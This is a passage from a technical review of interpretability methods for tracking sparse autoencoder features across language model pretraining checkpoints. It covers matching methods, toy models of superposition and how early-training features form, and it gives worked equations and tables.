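A small enough learning rate makes this bound arbitrarily small, but over $n$ steps it grows to $n\eta LG$. If one step can change an activation by 0.5% of its length, the bound for 1,000 steps is five times that length. Two vectors of equal length are never further apart than twice their length, so a bound this large rules out nothing. The later SAEs in the example above are 5,000 steps apart.

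The real changes are probably far smaller than the bound because successive updates partly cancel, but this has to be measured. Pythia's developers used the Adam optimizer, whose steps are not proportional to the gradient, so the inequality doesn't apply to Pythia exactly as written. The inequality also covers activations rather than latents, and an SAE trained on slightly different activations can still learn a different dictionary.

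Xu and colleagues accept most of this. They say it isn't feasible to follow every early latent consistently to the end of training, partly because the checkpoints are too sparse and partly because activations that start out distinct can merge. They present SAE-Track as a tool for studying feature dynamics and don't claim strict tracking.

### Does an inherited index follow a feature?

A latent's index identifies a position in the dictionary, and the feature at that position can change during training. Xu and colleagues found that some latents that responded to one token early on later responded to another token or to a broader concept, which they call "shifting". A plot of such a latent's history is continuous even though the latent has come to represent a different feature.

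A latent can also wrongly appear stable because its SAE had too little training to move it. A ReLU latent that never fires gets no gradient, so its decoder vector stays where it was. Xu and colleagues exclude such latents. Latents that fire rarely are harder to deal with. A latent that fires on one token in a million gets about 15 examples in 15 million tokens, which may be too few to follow a real change in the model.

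Starting separate SAEs from the same decoder vectors can nearly halve the final distance between their dictionaries. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) examined archetypal SAEs, which build each decoder vector as a weighted average of typical activations. Earlier work had reported that these dictionaries were unusually stable across runs, but the runs all started from the same decoder vectors, so the distance between them was zero before training. When ordinary TopK SAEs were trained on the same model, Pythia-160M, their final distance was 0.112 from a shared start and 0.200 from random starts (0 would mean identical directions).

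Some of the continuity in an SAE-Track series could likewise come from the copied weights, especially since every SAE after the first is trained only briefly.

A related concern is that early SAEs might fill the dictionary and leave too little room for features that form later. As a control, Xu and colleagues report in their appendix that they started with the final SAE and trained it on successively earlier checkpoints. The progress measures and decoder similarities followed the same overall pattern as in the forward series, so the forward order is unlikely to have produced that pattern.

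This is weaker evidence about individual latents, because a backward series also copies weights at every checkpoint, which could make both directions look smooth. This problem affects the decoder similarities, but largely doesn't affect the basic version of the progress measure, which needs an SAE only to choose the 25 tokens at the final checkpoint. A more direct test would be to train a fresh SAE at a middle checkpoint and compare how many of the inherited latents it recovers with how many a second fresh SAE recovers.

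Tracking across the series can also become unreliable when nearly all activations point in the same direction, as happened briefly early in the training of one small Stanford GPT-2 model. Random tokens then looked as similar to each other as related ones, and the progress measure dropped to almost zero. Xu and colleagues suggest analysing only the checkpoints after such a collapse.

### Matching independent autoencoders

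Independent training removes the shared start. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, trained separate TopK SAEs at seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M: steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000. They covered four layers of each model. They then ran the same 20,000 tokens through every checkpoint and recorded how active each latent was on each token. For a latent $u$ at one checkpoint and a latent $v$ at the next, they computed the Pearson correlation

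$$r(u,v)=\frac{\sum_s (a_u(s)-\bar a_u)(a_v(s)-\bar a_v)}{\sqrt{\sum_s (a_u(s)-\bar a_u)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_s (a_v(s)-\bar a_v)^2}},$$

where $a_u(s)$ is the activation of $u$ on token $s$ and $\bar a_u$ is its average. Two latents that respond to the same tokens have a high correlation wherever their decoder vectors point.

The Hungarian algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing with the largest total correlation. Stecher and colleagues treat a pair as one stable latent if its correlation is at least 0.5. They count an unmatched latent as a death if it comes from the earlier checkpoint and as a birth if it comes from the later one. A chain of stable matches forms a lineage, and they use these lineages to identify about 50 long-lasting latents in each model.

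The reason for optimizing the total is easiest to see with two latents at each checkpoint:

| | Later latent C | Later latent D |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier latent A | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Earlier latent B | 0.85 | 0.20 |

A greedy method takes the best pair first, A with C at 0.90. That leaves B with D at 0.20, below the threshold, so the method reports that B died and D was born. The Hungarian algorithm pairs A with D and B with C, for a total of 1.65 instead of 1.10. Both pairs pass the threshold, so it reports no deaths or births.

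Applying the threshold after the assignment can also create false events. Suppose A's correlations with two latents are 0.60 and 0.45, and B's correlations with the same two are 0.45 and 0.10. The algorithm maximizes the total correlation, so it chooses the two 0.45 pairs over the 0.60 and 0.10 pairs. Both chosen pairs then fall below the 0.5 threshold, and the 0.60 match is lost. Setting all correlations below 0.5 to zero before the assignment would prevent this.

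The choice of algorithm may matter less than these examples suggest. When Gerasimov and colleagues matched decoder directions across seeds, nearest-neighbour matching and the Hungarian algorithm produced matches that overlapped by 97.8%. The threshold for accepting a match matters more, because the Hungarian algorithm gives every latent a partner even if it has no good match. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) similarly notes that matching encoders and decoders separately can pair many latents the same way, even when far fewer of those pairs are closely aligned.

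Errors also build up along a lineage. If each transition wrongly breaks 10% of the lineages that should continue, 53% will remain intact after all six transitions. A lineage can also join unrelated latents, because the first and third latents can be uncorrelated even when each has a correlation of 0.7 with the second.

### What the small training budget does to the labels

Stecher and colleagues' SAEs had very little training for their size. Those for Pythia-160M have 49,152 latents each and trained for 4,000 steps of 64 activations, or 256,000 activations. The first SAE in Xu and colleagues' series trained on more than a thousand times as many activations. With 32 latents active at a time, the average latent in the Pythia-160M SAEs fired only about 170 times during training, so the dictionaries probably depend heavily on the random seed.

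The study partly protects against this by counting a latent as alive only if it fires on at least 0.5% of tokens, or 100 of the 20,000. At the final checkpoint of Pythia-160M, 2,408 of roughly 197,000 latents met this condition. The study therefore follows latents that fire unusually often, and a latent for a particular landmark or legal phrase would hardly ever qualify.

Repeating the analysis with other seeds changed the number of long-lasting latents by at most 12%. But two SAEs could each contain 50 such latents and share few of them. Without a baseline that applies the 0.5 rule to SAEs trained on the same checkpoint, we can't tell how much of the birth and death rates comes from changes in the model and how much from differences between dictionaries.

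Counts of dead latents can be misleading. In the last layer of Pythia-160M, the number of live latents fell from 612 at step 80,000 to 39 at step 120,000, while the model's prediction loss kept improving. Over the same period, the activations became concentrated in far fewer dimensions (their effective rank fell from 84 to 28, and then to 13 by the end of training). The SAE could no longer reconstruct them well, and substituting its reconstruction for the layer's activations did more damage than replacing them with their average. Ten times as much SAE training left 38 live latents instead of 37 at the final checkpoint, so too little training doesn't explain the collapse here. Stecher and colleagues treat the collapse as specific to that layer, and it shouldn't be taken to mean that the model lost more than 500 features.

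### Which similarity to match on

Matching latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors fails when features rotate between checkpoints. Ge and colleagues report features turning by nearly 90 degrees around step 1,000, which gives a cosine near zero. Matching on direction would therefore count each of these features as one that disappeared and another that formed, even if it kept responding to the same tokens.

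Decoder cosine can also overstate how similar two latents are. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) constructs a dictionary in which one latent fires when a feature is weak and another fires when it is strong. The two never fire on the same token, but their decoder directions are identical, so direction alone can't distinguish them.

A large average activation causes a different kind of false agreement, because vectors near that average all point in roughly the same direction. Brzozowski and Chung clustered Pythia-160M's activations and found that the mean cosine similarity between cluster centres was 0.362, which fell to 0.002 after they subtracted the average activation.

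Rotation doesn't affect matching by firing patterns, which compares only the tokens on which latents fire. But Suvorikova and colleagues also construct two latents that always fire together and have perpendicular decoder vectors, so a perfect match in firing doesn't imply a shared direction. Like a crosscoder, this kind of matching can't distinguish a feature that rotates from one replaced by another feature that fires on the same tokens.

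Splits also cause errors when latents are matched by their firing patterns. If a latent splits into parts that fire on separate tokens, each part's similarity to the original is the square root of its share of the original's squared activation. This is exact for cosine similarity and nearly exact for Pearson correlation when the latents fire rarely. Two equal parts each score 0.71, so Hungarian matching pairs one with the original and the other counts as a birth. Five equal parts each score 0.45, which is below the 0.5 threshold, so the split counts as one death and five births.

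TopK SAEs also add noise, because a latent switches off completely when it drops just below the top $k$. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) used public TopK SAEs for small Pythia models and found that removing a single latent at one layer changed the set of active latents at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. Small changes between checkpoints presumably have similar effects.

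The choice of measure can greatly change the result. Suvorikova and colleagues compared five SAEs trained with different seeds on TinyStories-1M, a very small model. At a threshold of 0.7, about 1% of latents had a counterpart when matched by decoder cosine, compared with 29% to 31% when matched by firing pattern, depending on the test text. The second figure is probably too high, because each dictionary had only 64 latents with 16 active at a time, so latents often fire together by chance. Even so, a reported share of persisting features means little unless the measure is stated.

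### Optimal transport

One-to-one matching cannot represent one latent splitting into several. Suvorikova and colleagues instead use optimal transport, which finds the way to move a quantity from one set of places to another with the smallest total penalty. Each latent has a mass equal to its share of its dictionary's total squared activation. Moving mass from latent $j$ in the first dictionary to latent $k$ in the second carries a penalty of $2(1-\rho_{jk})$ per unit, where $\rho_{jk}$ is the cosine similarity of their firing patterns. The solution is a table of the amounts moved, $P_{jk}$, whose row totals equal the masses in the first dictionary and whose column totals equal those in the second.

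Suppose a latent splits into two that take 70% and 30% of its squared activation. Their similarities to the original are 0.84 and 0.55. Hungarian matching pairs the original with the larger part and labels the smaller part a birth, even though both similarities exceed 0.5. Optimal transport sends 70% of the original's mass to one part and 30% to the other, which describes the split correctly. It can also describe absorption, where a general latent stops firing on tokens that a more specific latent has taken over. The fraction of mass that moves to the specific latent then equals the fraction of the general latent's squared activation that it absorbed.

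Both results hold for a few latents in isolation, but in a full dictionary all the latents draw on the same limited mass. If all latents have equal mass and the dictionaries are the same size, optimal transport reduces to Hungarian matching.

Transport handles disappearance badly because it must reassign all of a vanished feature's mass, even if only poor matches are available. The disappearance goes undetected unless the researcher limits how dissimilar matched latents can be. The usual algorithm also smooths the solution, and too much smoothing creates false splits. When Suvorikova and colleagues compared an SAE with itself, light smoothing sent 99.8% of the mass back to the same latents, but the heaviest setting they tried sent back only 21%. Weighting by squared activation could also put most of the mass on latents that respond to massive activations. The researchers' comparisons are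 all between seeds, so the method's performance on checkpoints is unknown.

A match can also be checked by testing the latents' effects on the model's output. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting how many matched pairs pass such a test, alongside how many have a high decoder cosine. In the vision model DINOv2, the share of pairs that passed was higher at layer 11 than at layer 6. Suvorikova and colleagues show that a high cosine isn't enough, because nearly parallel decoder vectors can have opposite effects on the output if later layers ignore the component the vectors share.

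### Making dictionaries more reproducible

Matching independently trained SAEs would be more reliable if their latents depended less on the random seed. The simplest way to reduce this dependence is to use a smaller dictionary. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 91.8% of latents had a match in another seed with a dictionary of 512 latents, compared with 87.0% with 4,096 and 54.5% with 32,768. However, the smaller dictionaries leave out most specific features.

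Other methods change the training itself. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, start from the observation that many latents in ordinary SAEs have encoder and decoder vectors that are almost perpendicular. Consider an SAE with one latent, no biases and a single activation $x$ to rebuild. Perfect reconstruction requires $x = (w\cdot x)\,d$, where $w$ is the encoder vector and $d$ the decoder vector. Since $x$ must then be a multiple of $d$, it follows that $w \cdot d = 1$. They impose this condition on every latent by training a free vector $a$ and setting

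$$w = a + \frac{1 - a\cdot d}{\lVert d\rVert^2}\, d.$$

This adds no settings to tune. On Gemma 2 2B, the resulting dictionaries were more similar across seeds than ordinary ones throughout training. In ReLU SAEs with 4,096 latents, the share of latents that never fire fell from about 20% to nearly zero. By contrast, archetypal SAEs that started from random weights converged on one another at about half the rate of ordinary TopK SAEs.

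Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new SAE with those most likely to reappear across seeds. After brief further training, the new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. Using this method to track features would require training several SAEs per checkpoint, and the new SAEs would need independent pools to avoid the shared-start problem.

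*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) adds a penalty on the SAE's weights. *C²R* (2026) adds a penalty that targets feature splitting and absorption. Its benchmark scores varied little over five seeds, but that doesn't show that each run learned the same latents. These methods have mostly been tested on fully trained models. With any of them, decoder matching could still miss a real feature if its direction changed too much between checkpoints.

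### The three approaches compared

*Learning to Read Out* makes a rare direct comparison between separate SAEs and a joint dictionary, using the weights of Pythia-160M's output layer instead of activations. An SAE trained only on the final checkpoint failed to reconstruct the early ones. Thirty-two SAEs, each trained on its own checkpoint, reconstructed those checkpoints but used far more active latents than the joint dictionary did.

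| Approach | What fixes a latent's identity | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One crosscoder for all checkpoints | A firing pattern shared across the run | About as much computation as a full SAE per checkpoint; memory grows with the number of checkpoints | Merges features that fire on the same tokens; divides one frequent feature among several latents |
| SAEs trained in sequence | An index copied from the previous SAE | One full SAE, then at most a twentieth of its training per checkpoint; must run in order | Shows continuity where a latent has changed its subject or had too little training to move |
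| Independent SAEs, matched afterwards | Similarity of direction, firing pattern or effect, above a chosen threshold | A full SAE per checkpoint, which can run in parallel; extra seeds for a baseline | Reports false deaths and births when dictionaries differ by chance, features rotate or latents split |

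## Feature formation in toy models where the true features are known

All three approaches can indicate feature births, deaths and rotations that never happened, and nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check the results against. In a toy model, the researcher invents the features and decides how often each one occurs. The network is also small enough that the researcher can see directly from its weights whether a feature has formed.

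### The toy model of superposition

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained a network to copy its input through a bottleneck. The input $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers, one for each feature. Each number is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and expands it again using the same weights:

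$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b).$$

The loss is the squared copying error, with each feature's error multiplied by a chosen importance. Column $W_i$ of the weight matrix is the direction of feature $i$. Its length is close to 1 if the network represents the feature and close to 0 if it doesn't, so no dictionary is needed.

With five features and two hidden dimensions, which features the network stores depends on how sparse they are. If the features are always active, the network gives the two most important ones perpendicular directions and ignores the rest. If each feature is zero 80% of the time, the network stores four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five in a pentagon. As with the three directions in a plane described earlier, the ReLU removes the interference between opposite directions unless both features are active at once.

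To measure how much room a feature gets, Elhage and colleagues define its dimensionality as

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat W_i\cdot W_j)^2},$$

where $\hat W_i$ is $W_i$ rescaled to length 1 and the sum includes feature $i$ itself. For three unit vectors 120 degrees apart, the dot product of any two is $-1/2$, so each has $D = 1/(1+\tfrac14+\tfrac14) = 2/3$. The three features share two dimensions equally. A feature in an opposite pair has a dimensionality of 1/2, one with a dimension to itself has 1, and one that the network ignores has 0.

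A feature's dimensionality can change even when its vector does not. Suppose the hidden layer has one dimension, the first feature has $W_1 = 1$, and a second feature grows in the opposite direction, with $W_2 = -\epsilon$. Then $D_1 = 1/(1+\epsilon^2)$ and $D_2 = \epsilon^2/(1+\epsilon^2)$. As $\epsilon$ goes from 0 to 1, $D_1$ falls from 1 to 1/2. The first feature's decoder norm, which Ge and colleagues use to measure presence, would not change.

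### Jumps during training

Elhage and colleagues looked only briefly at training, using a model with many equally important and equally sparse features, all of which ended up in opposite pairs. They plotted each feature's dimensionality over time and found that some features jumped between values and swapped places instead of settling gradually at 1/2. The loss dropped at the same moments, slightly at the first jump and more at the second. They suspect that the smooth loss curves of larger models consist of many small jumps like these.

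In another experiment, six features shared three dimensions. They came in two groups of three, and the features in each group always occurred together. Training went through distinct stages, each visible in the loss curve and corresponding to a simple movement of the vectors. The model first reached a linear solution, like the one principal component analysis gives. It ended with the features at the corners of an octahedron, each opposite a feature from the other group. This was one of a few paths the model could take.

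### The simplest formation curve

A single feature is enough to show why formation can look sudden. Let a network with one weight $w$, and no ReLU or bias, multiply its input by $w$ to encode it and by $w$ again to decode it. It outputs $w^2x$, and its average loss is

$$L = \tfrac12 s(1-w^2)^2,$$

where $s$ is the feature's importance multiplied by the average of $x^2$. For the sparse inputs above, that average is $(1-S)/3$, so $s$ is proportional to how often the feature occurs. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with very small steps,

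$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\frac{dL}{dw} = 2sw(1-w^2).$$

Now let $u = w^2$, the share of the input that the network reproduces. Since $du/dt = 2w\,dw/dt$,

$$\frac{du}{dt} = 4su(1-u).$$

This is the equation for logistic growth. Starting from $u_0$, the feature is half formed at

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{1}{4s}\ln\frac{1-u_0}{u_0}.$$

With $u_0 = 0.01$, the times are:

| $s$ | 10% formed | 50% formed | 90% formed |
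|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 1.15 | 1.70 |
| 0.25 | 2.4 | 4.6 | 6.8 |
| 0.01 | 60 | 115 | 170 |

A feature that occurs a quarter as often, or matters a quarter as much, takes four times as long to form.

The equation describes continuous growth. The growth rate is proportional to $u$ at first, so a feature that starts out tiny stays tiny for a long time. A smaller $u_0$ lengthens this delay without slowing the rise that follows. For $s = 1$, reducing $u_0$ from one in a hundred to one in a million triples the half-time to 3.45, but the rise from 10% to 90% still takes 1.10.

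The spacing of checkpoints adds to the effect. In the table, every feature takes 2.8 times as long to reach 90% as to reach 10%, whatever its $s$. Pythia's early checkpoints double in step number, so the whole rise would fit between two or three of them. On a logarithmic time axis, a rare feature's rise would look as steep as a common one's. A feature that seems to appear suddenly between two checkpoints may therefore have followed a smooth curve.

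Slow formation can also look like superposition. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a toy model with 20 features and 20 dimensions, so the features have no need to share dimensions. After 1,500 training steps, about 8% of the features looked superposed at a sparsity of 95%, and about 82% at 99%. After 8,000 steps, none did. At 1,500 steps, the rare features had appeared in too few batches to finish forming.

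Whether and when a feature forms depends on more than its frequency, because other features may already occupy the space. In the model with a single hidden dimension, suppose the first feature is in place at $W_1 = 1$, the biases are zero, only one feature is active at a time, and the second feature starts at a small value $v$. If $v$ is negative, the ReLU removes the interference, and the second feature follows the logistic curve as if it were alone. If $v$ is positive, each feature interferes with the other's output, which adds $\tfrac12(s_1+s_2)v^2$ to the loss, while growing from zero to $v$ reduces the loss by only about $s_2v^2$. When $s_1 > s_2$, the increase is larger than the reduction, and $v$ shrinks back to zero. The sign of one random starting weight then determines whether the second feature forms. In a wider layer, a feature's vector can turn in other directions, but it may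 still be unable to grow until the other vectors move.

### Transitions between polygons

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, worked out where training stalls in such a model. Their model had six features and two dimensions, with exactly one feature active at a time, so the loss can be written as an exact formula. They proved that regular polygons of four, five or six features are critical points, where the gradient is zero. Near a critical point, training almost stops and the loss curve flattens. When the weights move away, the loss drops.

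In the longest observed sequence, the network moved from variants of a square to a pentagon. Neighbouring features are 90 degrees apart in a square and 72 in a pentagon, so the four existing features have to turn when a fifth is added. If they keep their order and share the movement as evenly as possible, two of them turn by 9 degrees and two by 27. Their vectors also grow by 17%, and their biases fall from 0 to −0.28 to suppress the new interference. The four features still represent the same things, so a tracker that treated every rotation or change in norm as a change in the feature would be wrong about all four.

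The next drop in the loss involves no new feature. The network keeps its pentagon and only changes its output for the missing sixth feature from zero to that feature's average value of 1/12, which lowers the loss from 0.0687 to 0.0618. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) presents a theory of two-layer networks in which each drop in the loss corresponds to learning one new feature. This example shows that the correspondence can't be assumed elsewhere.

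The hexagon, which represents all six features, has an even lower loss of 0.0482. But Chen and colleagues never saw a training run go from five features to six. They saw that transition only in the Bayesian posterior, the probability distribution over weights given the data, where the hexagon became dominant between 600 and 700 training examples. Elhage and colleagues likewise found that gradient descent has trouble moving from one arrangement to another. So a feature can be absent from a final checkpoint even though the network had room for it and representing it would have lowered the loss.

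Chen and colleagues started some of these runs next to a square to make transitions easier to see, and drew the starting points of the others from the posterior for 100 examples. The runs are therefore not a fair sample of what happens from random weights. The researchers also related the drops to increases in the local learning coefficient, which a later section covers.

### One after another, or all at once

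The logistic curve implies that features form in order of frequency and importance. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found such an order only in networks with enough room for every feature.

Their data had 1,024 features. Feature $i$ occurred with a frequency proportional to $i^{-a}$, and the network had to output it multiplied by $i^{-b}$. When each feature has its own dimension, the learned share of feature $i$ grows as $1-e^{-\lambda_i t}$, with $\lambda_i$ proportional to $i^{-a}$. This curve has no slow start, because the network learns one weight per feature instead of using the same weight twice. Frequency still sets the pace, and the boundary between learned and unlearned features moves steadily towards the rare ones. The loss then falls as $t^{-\alpha}$, with

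$$\alpha = \frac{a+2b-1}{a}.$$

When Chen and colleagues compressed the features into 512 dimensions or fewer, $\alpha$ was close to 1 whatever the values of $a$ and $b$. For $a = 1.1$ and $b = 0$, the formula for the uncompressed network gives 0.09. Halving the loss takes about 2,000 times as much training with an exponent of 0.09, but only twice as much with an exponent of 1. The "tenfold acceleration" they report is the ratio of these exponents, and it applies only to the middle of training. Eventually the compressed network runs out of capacity and its loss levels off.

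Their explanation is that compression mixes frequent and rare features, so every trainable weight receives a signal from both. The errors on individual features then fall together. At time 1,000, the uncompressed network had learned about 400 features and barely started on the rest, while the compressed one was partway through learning all 1,024.

If language models worked like this, rare features would not form late. But the experiment can't establish that, because the feature directions were random and fixed. Training adjusted only the output biases and a matrix between compression and decompression, so the network learned to use directions it already had. The uncompressed network also lacked the ReLU and the bias, so superposition wasn't the only difference between the two networks. Chen and colleagues don't fully explain the exponent of 1, which their linear analysis doesn't produce.

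Frequency matters when the network learns its own directions. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, trained Elhage and colleagues' model with 10,000 features and various widths. Narrow networks represented only some of the features, and favoured the frequent ones. As the width $m$ increased, the networks also represented rarer features, until all had a direction at a critical width that grows roughly as $\bar E\log(n/\bar E)$, where $\bar E$ is the average number of features active at once. This order comes from comparing trained networks of different widths, and features may form in a different order within one training run. The result is also relevant to comparisons between model sizes, because a feature that Pythia-6.9B has and Pythia-160M lacks may be one the smaller model never had room for, however long it trained.

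### Do dictionaries recover known features?

In these experiments, researchers could read the features from the weights. For a language model, they have to rely on a dictionary, and they can use synthetic data to test how well a dictionary works.

Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, generated 64-dimensional activations from 256 known features, some of which could occur only together with a "parent" feature. He trained 200 ReLU SAEs on these activations with an L1 penalty, using ten combinations of settings. He counted a feature as recovered when a separate latent had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with it. The SAEs reconstructed the activations almost perfectly but recovered only 0.42% of the features on average. The median feature's best match had a similarity of 0.47 to 0.73, depending on the settings, compared with about 0.35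 for random directions.

Doubling the amount of training for the best-aligned 256-latent setting raised the median similarity only from 0.727 to 0.729, and switching to small random batches led to the same plateau. Doubling the dictionary to 512 latents helped most, but still recovered only 3.6% of the features.

However, the penalties in this experiment were very weak. In the dictionaries with 256 latents, an average of at least 75 were active per sample (counting even tiny activations), compared with four to eight true features. That many vectors can reconstruct most points in a 64-dimensional space regardless of their exact directions. Practical SAEs are much sparser, so the result mainly shows that good reconstruction is not evidence that an SAE has recovered the true features when many latents are active at once.

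In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) removed that objection by giving each SAE the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. Their data had 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. When all features were equally frequent, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. Three other designs, including BatchTopK and JumpReLU, recovered almost none while explaining about 67% of the variance. With more realistic, unequal frequencies, TopK recovered 43% and the others recovered between 7% and 9%.

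Almost all the features that the SAEs recovered were among the most frequent. Frequency also affects when a feature forms. If rare features form late, as the logistic curve predicts, SAEs will tend to miss the features that form late, and counting the new features found at each checkpoint will make feature formation seem to end earlier than it does.

The usual quality checks might not reveal the problem. On real activations from Gemma 2 2B, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions whose encoder or decoder they kept at or near its random starting values. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained ones.

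Dictionaries do better in the test that most resembles a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026, *SynthSAEBench*) generated data from 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, the width of Pythia-160M. The features were correlated and arranged in a hierarchy from general to specific. They scored each SAE latent on how well its activity predicted the activity of the true feature closest to it in direction. The best SAEs reached an F1 score of about 0.88, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. Linear probes trained with the correct labels reached 0.974.

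This test is easier partly because only about 34 features were active at once in 768 dimensions, a much lower density than in the other two experiments. It is also easier because the score excludes features the dictionaries left out, and with just 4,096 latents they could cover at most a quarter of the features. The results suggest that the latents a dictionary does learn can be fairly accurate detectors, but that the dictionary as a whole gives a poor account of which features exist.

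### Testing a tracker against known births

A checkpoint tracker has to recover features from a set of activations and correctly date when they formed. No one appears to have published a test that runs a crosscoder, a series of SAEs or a matching method on a toy model's checkpoints and compares the resulting formation dates with the known ones.

The closest experiment is by Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*. They built two synthetic "models" from 2,048 known concepts, of which 51 belonged only to the first and 51 only to the second. They also randomly transformed the second model's directions, so that a shared concept had a different direction in each model. This resembles comparing two checkpoints when we know which features formed or vanished between them, and when the directions of the shared features have rotated heavily.

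All three kinds of crosscoder tested learned the exclusive concepts later in their own training than the shared ones. A design that reserves some latents for each model was best at finding the exclusive concepts, but it usually also gave more false positives. On a training run, the same bias would make a crosscoder slow to learn features that exist at only some checkpoints, so stopping its training early would leave a dictionary made up mostly of long-lived features. This could partly explain why Ge and colleagues found that most latents last for more than 60% of the checkpoints, though nobody has measured how much.

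Researchers can record the true history of features in toy models. *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting* (2026) follows known features in networks that learn a series of tasks. It activates one feature at a time and measures the length of the resulting vector and its overlap with the other features' vectors. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) begins with a toy model whose features are known, then uses crosscoders to follow features in deep networks. It warns against treating the crosscoder's features as ground truth.

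A proper test would combine the two steps. One could train Elhage and colleagues' model on features of widely varying frequency, save checkpoints at Pythia's spacing, and define a feature's birth as the point where $\lVert W_i\rVert^2$ reaches half its final value. One could then fit a crosscoder to the hidden activations and measure its error in dating each birth, as well as the number of false births and missed features. The change from square to pentagon would be a useful case to include, because one feature is born while the four existing features rotate.

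### How far the results carry over

Even a tracker that passed such a test could fail on a language model. The toy model receives its features as input, while a language model has to compute them from tokens. A feature for the plural subject of a sentence can't form until earlier layers compute something like number and grammatical role, however often plural subjects occur. The logistic curve doesn't account for such prerequisites. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what generalizes to real networks. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they are correlated, so a recovery rate measured on synthetic data can't be used as an estimate for Pythia.

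Toy models are more useful as a source of counterexamples. If the loss can drop in a network with six features without a new feature forming, then attributing a drop in a language model's loss to a new feature requires separate evidence.

Toy models also give researchers predictions to test on real checkpoints. Some involve dimensionality, which researchers can estimate in Pythia, as the next section describes. Another is that a feature ten times rarer should take ten times as long to form. Pythia's training data are public, so researchers can count how often a property occurs. The exact ratio probably won't hold, because the Adam optimizer divides each update by the recent size of the gradient, which gives rare features larger steps than plain gradient descent would.

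## What changes in the first few thousand steps of pretraining

An untrained language model gives every token roughly the same probability. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so its loss starts near $\ln 50{,}000 \approx 10.8$ nats (natural-log units) per token. Stecher and colleagues report that the loss of Pythia-160M is still above 5 nats at step 1,000 and ends at about 2.9. So roughly 70% of the total improvement happens in the first 0.7% of training. Most of the features that crosscoders find in the finished model have barely started to form by step 1,000.

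### Two populations of latents

Ge and colleagues plotted the decoder norms of 50 randomly chosen latents from each of their two main crosscoders and saw two patterns. Initialization latents have large norms at step 0, when the weights are random. Their norms drop suddenly around step 128, recover, and then decline slowly for the rest of training. Emergent latents have small norms until about step 1,000. Their norms then grow and peak at widely varying times, and some of these latents appear only late in training.

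Both initialization latents and emergent latents also appeared in the other runs that Ge and colleagues checked. They inspected latents from the Stanford GPT-2 run by hand and found that the initialization latents carried information about single tokens, while the emergent ones captured more complex patterns. In layers 0 and 1 of Pythia-160M, most latents exist from initialization, while most of the middle layers look like layer 6, the one used for the main results.

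"Around step 1,000" is approximate because Pythia's only checkpoints from step 512 to step 2,000 are at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000. A latent that is absent at step 512 and growing at step 2,000 could have started forming anywhere in that range.

### What an untrained network can represent

A network with random weights already has features, because its embedding layer gives each token its own random vector and the residual stream carries that vector upwards. In 768 dimensions, two random vectors typically have a cosine similarity of about $1/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.04$ in magnitude, so 50,000 of them can coexist with little interference. Each position in the text contains only one token, so these features are also about as sparse as features in superposition can be. A dictionary can therefore find a direction for the word "century" in these activations even though the network has not been trained.

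Random layers don't necessarily destroy this structure. Suppose an activation is $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where $z$ is a sparse list of feature strengths, the columns of $D$ are the features' directions and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon,$$

which has the same sparse list $z$ and new directions $WD$. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, use this argument to explain why dictionaries work on random networks. They also found that a random two-layer network could make its inputs look sparser than they were, and they leave open which effect matters more.

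In their main experiment, they trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they compared the trained model with its step 0 checkpoint and with versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same scale. A language model wrote a description of each sampled latent, and they scored the description by how well it predicted which tokens the latent fired on. In many settings, random and trained networks scored about the same. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that drew a new random vector every time a token occurred, so that a token such as "century" had no consistent embedding. Consistent token embeddings therefore seem to be most of what SAEs need to score well on this test.

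Latents in random networks tended to fire on one or a few tokens at every depth, while those in trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues saw a clearer gap in scores between trained and random networks in Pythia-70M than in the larger models, and they note that Bricken and colleagues had found a clear gap in one-layer transformers in 2023.

An initialization latent corresponds to a property of the input only in a weak sense. The activations preserve the property because the network hasn't scrambled it, but the model makes no useful predictions from it at step 0. A high decoder norm at step 0 is evidence only that a dictionary could recover the token from the activations.

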